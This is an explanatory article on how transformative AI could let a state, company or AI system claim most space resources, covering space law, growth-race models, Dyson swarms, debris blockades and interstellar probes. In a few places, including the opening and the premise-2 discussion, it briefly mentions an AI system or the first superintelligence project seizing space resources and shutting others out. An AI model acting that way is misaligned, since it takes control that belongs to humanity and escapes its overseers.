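# Claims on space resources after transformative AI: first movers, space law and proposals to wait

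## Space resources and the argument for deciding about them early

Space resources are the energy and materials beyond Earth, including the sunlight that misses our planet, the metals, water and rock of asteroids, moons and other planets, and the stars and planets of other systems. People have so far used almost none of them. A small group of philosophers and AI researchers argues that this could change within decades, or sooner, if AI comes to do most research and industrial work. They worry that a state, a company or an AI system could take most of what is within reach before humanity has decided what to do with it, and that this might be nearly impossible to undo. They therefore propose that governments agree on limits early, while nobody yet has the means to make such claims.

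### How much there is

| Quantity | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ watts |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Mass of the asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg |
| Mass of the Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg |
| Mass of all the planets | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg |
| Stars in the Milky Way | 100 to 400 billion |
| Stars in the reachable universe | about 10²¹ |

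Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. This fraction is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit, πr²/4πd², where r is 6,371 km and d is 150 million km. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives the fraction as "two-billionths", which read literally is more than four times too high. Its figure for human energy use, roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, is sound. The Sun therefore puts out about twenty trillion times the energy humanity now consumes.

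Waste heat also limits growth on Earth, so very large energy use has to happen elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the planet, Earth would warm by tens of degrees.

Space has less of an advantage over Earth in materials. The asteroid belt has about 3% of the Moon's mass and a tenth of the mass of Earth's continental crust. It is appealing because some asteroids contain metals that on Earth mostly sank into the core, and because asteroids' gravity is so weak that lifting material off them takes little energy. The planets hold far more material, around 450 times the mass of Earth, but most of it is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn.

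All of this is tiny compared with what lies further out. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a craft leaving now could eventually reach despite the expansion of space. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it contains about 10 billion galaxies, each with about 100 billion stars.

### How AI enters

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and technology at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Software alone does not put anything into orbit, so the argument depends on two further steps, one in research and one in industry.

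An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research, making AI progress very fast. Humans now write the software and design the chips, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, describe how AI would take over both jobs over time. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort. Suppose the quality of AI algorithms grows as research effort raised to the power r. If r is above 1, doubling the number of digital researchers more than doubles the quality of the software they run on, which supplies more researchers, and the loop continues until it hits some other limit. If r is below 1, the acceleration dies down. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, reports that past data are consistent with either case, with a good chance that r exceeds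 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

An industrial explosion is very fast physical growth once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. Faster growth could bring forward the point at which humanity needs energy from space. Energy use would match all the sunlight that falls on Earth after thirteen doublings from today's level, and the Sun's entire output after another thirty-one. Those forty-four doublings would take about fifteen centuries at 2% growth a year, but forty-four years at one doubling a year, a rate within the range MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible.

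The usual picture of the end state is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its energy output.

The last term is lock-in. MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adopts a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of civilisation is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards the uncertainty is significantly smaller and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. A locked-in feature can still change. If the first launches to other stars largely determined who would hold those stars a million years later, the launches would be a lock-in event even if the holders went on trading and changing. MacAskill accepts that "notable" and "significantly" are imprecise, and treats lock-in as a high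 degree of predictable path-dependence.

### The argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to setting out the argument in these steps, though no single text does so exactly. Separating the steps makes it easier to see which of them later disputes are about.

1. AI could soon make large-scale expansion into space feasible.
2. An actor with an early lead could end up with most of the resources.
3. The resulting distribution would be very hard to reverse.
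4. Existing law would not prevent this.
5. Humanity does not yet know how it should use the resources.
6. So states should limit claims on them until there has been deliberation.

Premise 1 is a forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at better than even, and think one could quite plausibly start by the mid-2030s. Current hardware trends are slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives an average doubling time of about three years for robot output. It also finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearing in robot joints, currently caps humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year, about thirty times present output. Launch prices have fallen to under $1,500 a kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, but even orbital data centres, a modest use of space by the standards of this debate, depend on a price of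 about $100 a kilogram or less, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*. Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) puts the space economy at $613 billion in 2025, around half a percent of world output, and much of that is satellite business serving customers on the ground. "Soon" would be hard to defend on present trends alone, so the premise depends on how much AI would speed up those trends.

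The evidence for premise 2 comes from growth models, military strategy and history. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which grew its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and still draws strength from that land. The analogy is imperfect because Russia conquered inhabited country, whereas the leader they imagine could outgrow everyone else without fighting, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that an actor with more than half of the world's resources might pull further ahead through ordinary accelerating growth, provided it did not trade. If so, the contest could be over before anyone built much in orbit, and control of space would be a result of winning rather than the cause. Forethought's *AGI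 and World Government* does include seizing space resources and shutting others out in a list of things the first superintelligence project might do, but it describes the list as speculative.

Whether early claims on space resources could later be reversed depends on physics and on the balance between attack and defence. History mostly counts against premise 3, because empires fall and borders move. MacAskill concedes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until new weapons were developed, but he replies that a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would have few such weapons left to discover.

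Lawyers can assess Premise 4 by examining treaty texts, what states do and what happens to states that break the rules. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation of celestial bodies, but states disagree about whether extracting resources counts as appropriation. The premise combines the claim that the law does not clearly forbid a grab on this scale with the claim that a sufficiently powerful leader could ignore the law if it did. Clearer drafting would help resolve the legal ambiguity but would not stop such a leader from ignoring the law.

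People persistently disagree about questions on which the best use of space resources depends, such as whether creating additional happy lives is good in itself and whether digital minds can be conscious. This disagreement supports premise 5, though no measurement settles it. MacAskill writes in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that "we simply don't, currently, have the wisdom" to recognise the right decision about how to use these resources. Someone who thinks that dispersed private owners generally find good uses for things could accept the disagreement but still not see why humanity needs a collective answer before the first claims. But that person should worry about premise 2, under which ownership would not be dispersed.

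Besides the five premises, the conclusion depends on the limits holding and on waiting doing more good than harm. Steps 4 and 6 are also in some tension. If present law fails because strong actors disregard it, the argument needs a reason to expect a new law to work better.

The argument still matters if its premises are uncertain. A reader who gave each of the five premises an 80% probability, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three, which is high given the stakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason similarly about preparation in general. They argue that much of it would waste little if the intelligence explosion never came, and they compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before there are signs of a fire.

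### Why early

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some problems can be left to later AI, but that space is different because some of the opportunities expire. The argument for waiting is that space law will not help if superintelligent systems turn out hostile, and that helpful ones would write better space law than we can.

One of their reasons is that agreements on outer space can last for decades. When they wrote in March 2025, the last significant one had stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, and they expected major new ones by around 2027. Negotiations also take years, and faster AI would not necessarily shorten them much.

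The most interesting reason to decide early is that nobody yet knows who will win the AI race. Take a state that thinks it has a 20% chance of ending up with all the resources and an 80% chance of ending up with none. If additional resources are worth less to it the more it already has, it will prefer a guaranteed fifth to the gamble, because u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1), where u is the value it places on a share and u(0) = 0. Every state in that position has a motive to sign a sharing agreement, but the winner loses that motive once the outcome is known. The argument depends on diminishing returns. An actor that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would be indifferent between the guaranteed share and the gamble.

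Deciding early here mostly means deciding to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes out of the solar system, at least temporarily or without wide approval. People could then use superintelligent help to work out how to govern settlement before it started.

### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) largely introduced the scale of the stakes to philosophy. Bostrom estimated how many lives the stars of the local supercluster could support and concluded that every year of delay in settling them forgoes an enormous number of potential lives. He then argued that, even for a utilitarian, speed matters far less than safety, because a small rise in the chance that settlement ever happens outweighs millions of years of delay. He did not ask who would own the stars. Later writers kept his reasoning about delay but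 extended it from avoiding extinction to also avoiding a bad or premature division of space resources.

In *Space governance*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse (2022) suggested that space settlement might be gradual or explosive. Gradual settlement would take a century or more, and its founding documents could matter as the United States constitution has. In explosive settlement, self-replicating probes launched more or less at once would carry their makers' values and institutions to most of the places that anyone will ever settle. He called the case "very speculative" and counted fewer than five people researching it from a long-term perspective. He was wary of delay as a strategy, since serious delay can require an infeasible amount of international agreement, and preferred to work out rules for property and disputes in advance.

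By 2025 the expected timetable had shortened. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed space governance among their "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life, alongside AI takeover, new weapons and the concentration of power. MacAskill recommended delay more readily in his essays that August than the 2022 profile had. More recent work focuses more on near-term strategy. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity, and whether it could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. The same few people wrote much of this small literature, so agreement between these texts is weak evidence that they are right.

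### The solar system and the stars

MacAskill gives two reasons for caring about space governance. The first is that resources inside the solar system could make one country or company more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The second is that almost all the resources anyone will ever be able to use are outside the solar system. Someone could consistently hold different views about the two.

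Resources inside and outside the solar system differ most in how soon they could be reached. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that the first Dyson swarm was 10 to 35 years away. Probes at 99% of the speed of light would need about a decade to reach the ten nearest star systems, and 30 billion years to reach most of the reachable galaxies. Rivals inside the solar system can also watch each other and perhaps intervene, because a signal takes hours at most. Between stars, news of a violation arrives years late, and nobody can overtake a probe that already travels at almost the speed of light.

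The law is also further along for asteroids than for other stars. The United States has recognised private rights in extracted space resources since 2015, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect states to settle rights over asteroid mining soon. Hardly anyone is negotiating over other stars. 80,000 Hours suggests that this could make agreement easier, because governments care little about such remote gains and can be generous with them, but concedes that this may not hold in practice.

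Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Sending one to each of the ten billion reachable galaxies would therefore take at least 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about fourteen seconds, while humanity would take roughly nine million years to use it at the present rate. Whoever controlled a large part of the Sun's output would therefore also have the means to send the first probes to other stars.

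## How an early lead in the solar system could become permanent

The argument therefore depends on whether one actor could come to control much of the Sun's output. Most writers envision a process that begins with a few solar collectors near a planet or an asteroid. The collectors power machines that dig up rock, refine it and launch it into space, where factories turn it into more collectors. The added power lets the machines process and launch more rock. Once the machines can make all their own parts, the system needs nothing from Earth and grows at a rate proportional to its size until some resource runs out.

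### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put numbers on this loop. The two Oxford researchers were interested in why we see no aliens, and wanted to know how hard it would be for a civilisation like ours to settle every galaxy within reach. They build their Dyson swarm out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron, and make five assumptions:

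- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the mining machines as useful power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into refining or losses.
- Material takes five years to become a working collector in the right orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is good enough to use.

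Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so in the first round the starting array catches 9 gigawatts and uses 0.3 gigawatts of that to lift material. Raising a kilogram to Mercury's escape velocity takes about nine megajoules, so the array lifts about 33 kilograms a second, or five million tonnes in five years. Half of that material is enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, at the 3.9 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

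A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun needs 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, about 55 doublings from the project's starting point. In the full calculation, Mercury is used up after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Processing the last material takes five more years, which would explain the 36 years that Jordan Stone, who wrote the forum post about three stages of competition for the long-term future, gives for the whole job. Stone says 99% of the mass is mined in the last four years. The total mined therefore grows a hundredfold in that time, doubling about every seven months. The discussion under Stone's post mistakes the five-year delay for the doubling time.

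The job would take 31 years once the machines existed, but Armstrong and Sandberg did not forecast when that would be. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows even if nobody can build it yet. They thought self-replicating machines and AI plausible "over the next few millennia". Starting with an array a thousand times smaller would add only ten doublings, or roughly six years. The processing delay matters more. If it were one year instead of five, the same arithmetic would give a doubling about every two months.

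Stone estimates that construction could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mostly on when transformative AI arrives, and that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years if its builders mined asteroids. When a reader asked where that range came from, he said it rested mostly on his own unpublished version of the Mercury model and should be taken as a subjective opinion. Forecasters doubt that construction would start soon after AGI, meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. will_aldred (2024) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* In late 2025, the forecast from 46 people stood at 0.3%.

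Even a small part of a swarm would change the balance of power. Collectors that caught 0.1% of the Sun's output would receive 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is 19 billion times humanity's energy use and 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If only a third of it became useful power, those multiples would be about 6 billion and 750,000. Stone's figure of 700 million times more energy than Earth matches neither comparison. It is close to what a complete swarm would deliver at one-third efficiency, relative to the sunlight reaching Earth, so he may have forgotten to divide by a thousand to get the figure for 0.1%. His broader point still holds, since a builder at 0.1% has already completed 45 doublings and has only ten left.

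### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors begin with equal equipment and grow at the same rate, but one begins earlier. If the lead is L and the doubling time is T, then from the moment both are growing the leader is R = 2^(L/T) times as large as the follower. If both keep growing until they have used up a fixed pool of resources, such as the available sunlight or the material in the asteroid belt, the leader ends up with R/(1 + R) of it. A one-year lead gives these results:

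| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to follower | Leader's share when the pool runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 | 67% |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 77% |
| 1 month | about 4,000 | 99.98% |

The lead becomes permanent because the unclaimed resources run out. While plenty remain, a follower that is a year behind reaches each size a year after the leader did. Once none remain, the follower can never get the last year of growth that the leader had, so its holdings stay smaller.

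The table assumes equal starting equipment. An actor that starts with a tenth of its rival's equipment needs a head start of 3.3 doublings to match it, which is more than 16 years at a five-year doubling time but little more than three months at a monthly one. Fast growth therefore lets a weak early starter beat a strong late one. A rich latecomer can also catch up by spending more if it notices soon enough. Stone estimates that an actor's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of feedback, so a rival who noticed then would need $40 billion to match an initial $500 million, which a large government could afford. After eight years at the same rate, matching it would cost over $3 trillion.

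The doubling time matters as much as the length of the lead, and the evidence on it is thin. Epoch AI found that wartime mobilisation and similar shocks have sped up production by factors of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to present robot output, these factors imply a doubling every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for better-established kinds. Much shorter doubling times would need a different way of building, because a new factory takes six to nine months to build at the fastest in China and over two years in most Western countries.

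In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Damon Binder estimates that an economy with free labour could double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites another study of his, on a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that might double in weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses a case for weekly doublings.

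At growth rates with some basis in present industry, a one-year lead would give an advantage of about two to five times. The near-total victory at the bottom of the table requires a doubling time that only living things have achieved so far. All these estimates are also for Earth, where parts can be delivered by road, whereas a trip to the asteroid belt takes months or years.

### Outgrowing everyone without a war

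MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a dominant leader that, unlike imperial Russia, would not need to fight for its gains. Those gains could still last, as Russia's did through repeated political upheavals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other peaceful ways to make a temporary lead permanent. The leader could buy exclusive rights to good sites for power generation, build solar farms on the high seas, file patents in bulk, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear international law would help by making other countries more likely to step in while they still could.

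Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether the leader in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. But once AI and robots supply the labour, an economy can turn its output into more labour, and its growth rate may rise as it gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant.

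If two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and don't trade with or copy each other, the larger one will have 86% of the total by the time it has grown tenfold and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of this growth. Hundredfold growth would still fit on Earth, because a hundred times today's energy use is only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

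The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and thinks a similar shift could take the United States to around 70%. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give it 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if output doubled every year, growth would make up even a threefold drop in less than two years.

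The spread of technology worries Davidson more. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German firms, for example, would use American AI to build robots in Germany. The leader could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort against the commercial interests of its own firms. Davidson thinks such an effort might happen after a coup, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian states behind.

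A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no humans would know them. On that view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That condition would be hard to meet, because a small country with a visible lead would be an obvious target for both.

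Davidson argues that a country could make an early economic lead permanent by taking resources in space. Without them, a country that had outgrown the others through better technology would eventually run out of things to invent, and the others would catch up. But if it had 90% of world output at its peak and took 90% of the solar system's resources while it still led, the others would have too little left to catch up. The leader would need only a share of resources proportional to its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a scramble for space would also enlarge the leader's share, so that a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Countries that expected to be shut out would have strong reasons to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson sets military responses aside and notes that most economists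 do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Davidson considers it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a firm with a monopoly on the best AI had $1 trillion of self-replicating equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson would bet against doublings that fast immediately after AGI, although he later added that they seemed more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

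### Stone's three stages

Stone divides the contest into three stages. Someone may first win control of Earth, through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, to the galaxy. He thinks the solar system matters far more than the galaxy, because an actor with even a partial swarm of solar collectors could stop others from leaving. In his example, one actor sends a craft to Alpha Centauri while another builds collectors at home. The builder soon has far more power for launching probes, and could interfere with the lasers that propel its rival's craft.

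Davidson objected, in a comment on Stone's post, that the contest might be over before anyone built much in orbit. Stone agreed that the two threats were similar, but replied that space might give a leader extra advantages. The leader could close off access to orbit, defend what it had reached first, or start an industrial explosion off Earth that paid off later, when growth on Earth had slowed. In another exchange, Stone suggested that a country well behind on Earth might put its effort into space and overtake the leader there.

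Stone guesses that the long-term future will be about 70% determined on Earth and 30% in the solar system, with almost nothing left for the galaxy. These numbers are one person's impressions, but if they are right and the contest on Earth has no winner, the solar system will settle nearly everything that remains. Davidson's objection is strongest if growth accelerates with size and the leader can stop others from copying its technology. If technology spreads, several powers would reach space with comparable means, and a head start there could still matter.

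### Keeping rivals out

A builder could keep its lead for longer if rivals didn't notice the project. Stone suggests that it could pass for asteroid mining for a while, since thin collectors are hard to see from Earth and miners need solar power anyway. He is only about 20% sure that someone could manage this, and doubts that it would last. Even two years of secrecy would help, because a builder whose equipment doubles every seven months would end them with about eleven times as much. But another reader pointed out that developing the missing technology quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Working collectors also give off waste heat as infrared light, so a project becomes easier to detect as it grows, and an agreement to monitor for such projects could expose it sooner.

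Collectors close to the Sun can also shade those further out. At half the distance, a quarter of the area intercepts the same light. Stone expects a race inward until heat or melting stops it, with the best design winning. That may not favour the first mover, because a latecomer with better materials could build inside the leader's orbit. Deliberately shading a rival also takes a very large swarm. If both swarms are spread evenly around the Sun, taking half of a rival's light means catching half of the Sun's total output, and an actor who can do that has mostly won already. A smaller swarm would be enough if the rival's collectors were bunched in a single plane.

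Blocking launches from Earth would be a more direct way to make a lead permanent. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note by Fin Moorhouse published by Forethought, examines whether orbital debris could do this. At orbital speed, a fragment of a few millimetres can end a mission. But a departing rocket crosses the crowded low orbits in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Moorhouse estimates the current risk at one mission-ending collision per two million launches.

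Debris could build up unintentionally, as collisions create fragments that cause more collisions, a runaway process called Kessler syndrome. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion, if avoidance and clean-up technology do not improve much and operators keep breaking disposal rules. Even so, a pessimistic estimate for the aftermath is 0.25 mission-ending collisions per launch. Each launch would then have an e^(−0.25), or 78%, chance of getting through, so each successful launch would cost about 28% more. The risk to satellites would be far greater, including those that states use to check compliance with arms control agreements.

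Moorhouse is more concerned about debris released deliberately. A rocket's chance of success falls exponentially with the number of expected collisions. With ten expected collisions per launch, it would take about 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of getting one rocket through, and with a hundred, practically no rocket would get through. On worst-case assumptions, his formula gives 5.8 × 10⁸ kilograms as the mass of debris needed to reach a hundred. That is 580,000 tonnes, but the note gives 58,000, and the error carries through to its cost estimates. At the $1,000 per kilogram he uses, the launches would cost about $580 billion, not the note's $60 billion. The world launched about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024. He also expects that the true requirement would be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times his worst-case figure.

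Shielding favours the rockets. A shield that stopped 99% of otherwise fatal hits would cut the expected number of fatal collisions from a hundred to one, raising a rocket's chance of survival from almost zero to 37%. The International Space Station already uses shields with a thin outer sheet that breaks up particles before they reach the wall behind it. Moorhouse estimates that a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9 would need around ten tonnes of such shielding, minus whatever its tank walls already provide. He thinks the escaping rockets would more likely than not win in the end.

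A would-be monopolist would also have to establish a self-sustaining presence off Earth and keep everyone else on Earth while that presence grew. Other states would see the launches and could attack the launch sites, and an actor strong enough to survive that response would hardly need debris to block its rivals. Moorhouse considers a debris blockade run from the Moon even less practical. He did not study sabotage of launch sites or attacks on rockets in flight, but he says these could be far more effective than debris, and they would be easier to organise while one company does most of the world's launching. A leader might not need to block anybody, however, because it could grow faster than its rivals.

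### What could slow the leader down

Most of the machinery needed to make an early lead permanent does not exist. One of Stone's critics said that today's work is as far from a self-replicating factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory. The groups now working on processing space materials or beaming power work separately and are short of money. Transformative AI is supposed to close the gap, but hardly anyone has studied how quickly it could. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of detailed engineering that assumes abundant AI labour, which was Binder's.

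Heat is a harder limit on how fast Mercury can be taken apart. Late in Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, a large fraction of the Sun's output goes to Mercury, and much of it turns into heat there. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates how quickly the planet could shed that heat. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates at most σAT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. To radiate the Sun's entire output, Mercury would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin, but the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000. At 2,000 kelvin, near the melting point of iron and rock, the planet can shed only about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If the power used for lifting equaled the heat radiated, disassembly would take about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and about 50 years at 4,000.

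This rules out the 31-year timetable, but most of the worry behind it remains. Seven times 10¹⁹ watts is over three million times humanity's present energy use, and the builder would reach the heat limit about two decades into the project. The limit would also help latecomers, because a leader stuck at a fixed power adds the same amount each year instead of doubling, so rivals still doubling elsewhere could catch up.

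Asteroids would ease the heat problem, because many small bodies have more surface to radiate from and much weaker gravity. They contain far less material than Mercury, but a swarm may not need much. A researcher who helped develop the Mercury model has since said that he prefers lightweight foil collectors, for which the biggest asteroids would provide enough material. Half the mass of the asteroid belt, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would come to about 28 grams per square metre, equivalent to an iron film nearly four thousandths of a millimetre thick.

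Stone suspects that bulk metal is less likely to limit growth than something rare, such as a material for onboard computers or the argon that some ion thrusters use as propellant. A shortage would lengthen everyone's doubling time and so reduce the value of a head start, but it would also give an advantage to whoever controlled the supply.

Rivals might also start at almost the same time. One commenter argued that a one-year gap would be decisive, so no country with the technology would allow one to open. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth, and would already be racing to grow, so the gaps would be weeks or months. A one-month lead would make the leader about 10% larger than a rival if equipment doubles every seven months, but twice as large if it doubles every month. A lead also secures a smaller share when there are many rivals. A leader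 twice the size of each of nine equal rivals would end up with 18% of the pool, and would need allies to control most of it.

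## Whether the first settlers of other stars could keep them

Whoever gained the lead in the solar system could next send machines to other stars. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this would take few resources and that the first settlers could keep the star systems they reached indefinitely. Physics supports the first claim fairly well, but the second rests on guesses about kinds of war that nobody has fought.

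### Settlement without passengers

The probes would carry no people. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, a machine that copies itself at the destination, from the probe, which also includes the rockets that slow the replicator down. The replicator would land on an asteroid, spread out solar collectors, extract material from the rock and build larger machines. Those would build factories and eventually a Dyson swarm, which would power launches to more stars. Engineers call this kind of probe a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-copying machines.

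Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind, so its mass is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit, from a 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to copy itself. They prefer a figure of 30 grams, which they defend by comparison with living things. A one-gram acorn, for example, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds an oak. The information the machine carries would add little to its mass, because by the estimate they use, three grams of DNA could store all the data in the world.

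The first settlers would send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy at once instead of spreading from star to star, because a distant galaxy takes longer to reach than a near one but hardly any more energy. Two or three generations of probes would then be enough to reach every star that anyone will ever reach.

### What the energy sum leaves out

A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), with v the probe's speed. At 99% of light speed, γ is about 7.1, so accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to that speed takes fourteen seconds of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse say less than a minute, which is correct but counts only kinetic energy. The table adds other energy requirements one at a time, using Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions.

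| Each row adds to the one above | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|
| Ten billion 1 kg probes, energy of motion only | 14 seconds |
| Collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power | 43 seconds |
| Launchers pass half of that power to the probes | 86 seconds |
| Forty probes per galaxy, because dust destroys most of them | 58 minutes |
| 5 kg probes with antimatter rockets for braking | 5.6 hours |
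| A 500-tonne payload instead of a 30-gram one | about 10,600 years |

A fixed launcher beats a rocket because the probe does not have to carry its launch fuel. One candidate is the coilgun, which pushes a projectile along a row of magnetic coils and could in theory waste almost no energy. It would have to be enormous, because even a probe accelerating at a million times Earth's gravity would need about 56 million kilometres, nearly the distance from the Sun to Mercury, to reach 99% of light speed. Lasers or particle beams would need no barrel, but they would have to stay aimed at the probe over a similar distance.

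At that speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes that must set out for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an area of one square centimetre and get about 31, which they round up to 40. Doubling the area would square the number, to more than 900. A five-kilogram probe with the assumed area would be over six metres long even if it were as dense as iron, and it would have to store antimatter. Shielding, which they ignore, might help. Flying more slowly would also help, since two probes per galaxy are enough at 80% of light speed or less.

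At the highest speed, the need to brake rules out most engines. To stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed, a fusion rocket would need a starting mass of over a billion tonnes, and a fission rocket would have to outweigh all the planets. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore have their fusion probes travel at 80% of light speed. These probes could still reach about 760 million galaxies, and launching them takes the six hours in the paper's title. The antimatter version assumes that antimatter can be made with little waste, which no existing process comes close to doing. They also consider one-kilogram probes without brakes, but those suit only the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of space removes most of a probe's speed before it arrives.

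The last row of the table mostly limits how much anyone could claim at once. Sending a single 500-tonne payload with antimatter brakes would take less energy than the Sun emits in a second. With 1% of a Dyson swarm, a builder could collect enough energy in about ten days to send one to each of the nearest ten thousand stars, if dust destroyed none of them. The conclusion about energy therefore holds despite what the calculation omits, as long as somebody can build the probe.

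### Launching first and arriving first

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups from the same civilisation racing for the same stars. If their technology is equal and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything, because it can send a slightly faster probe to every target. The weaker group can hope to surprise its rival, or put all its energy into a few targets and hope the stronger group does not notice.

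A head start matters much less over long distances. A probe at 99% of light speed falls behind a light beam by about 0.01 years for every light-year it travels. If the first mover launches such probes a year early, no follower can overtake them on the way to stars within about a hundred light-years. But on the way to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, a follower at 99.9% of light speed could leave 22,000 years later and still arrive first. Dust would be more dangerous to the faster probes, and each would need roughly 25 times as much energy, including what it takes to stop, but a follower who had meanwhile taken over most of the Sun's output could supply that energy.

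Sandberg also shows how a slower group might win by stopping on the way. In his example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a probe to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed, which takes 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years to fly there directly. If the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a final dash, it arrives after 214 years. It has to spend between seven and forty years gathering resources. The first group could have done the same, so Sandberg calls its direct flight a major strategic mistake.

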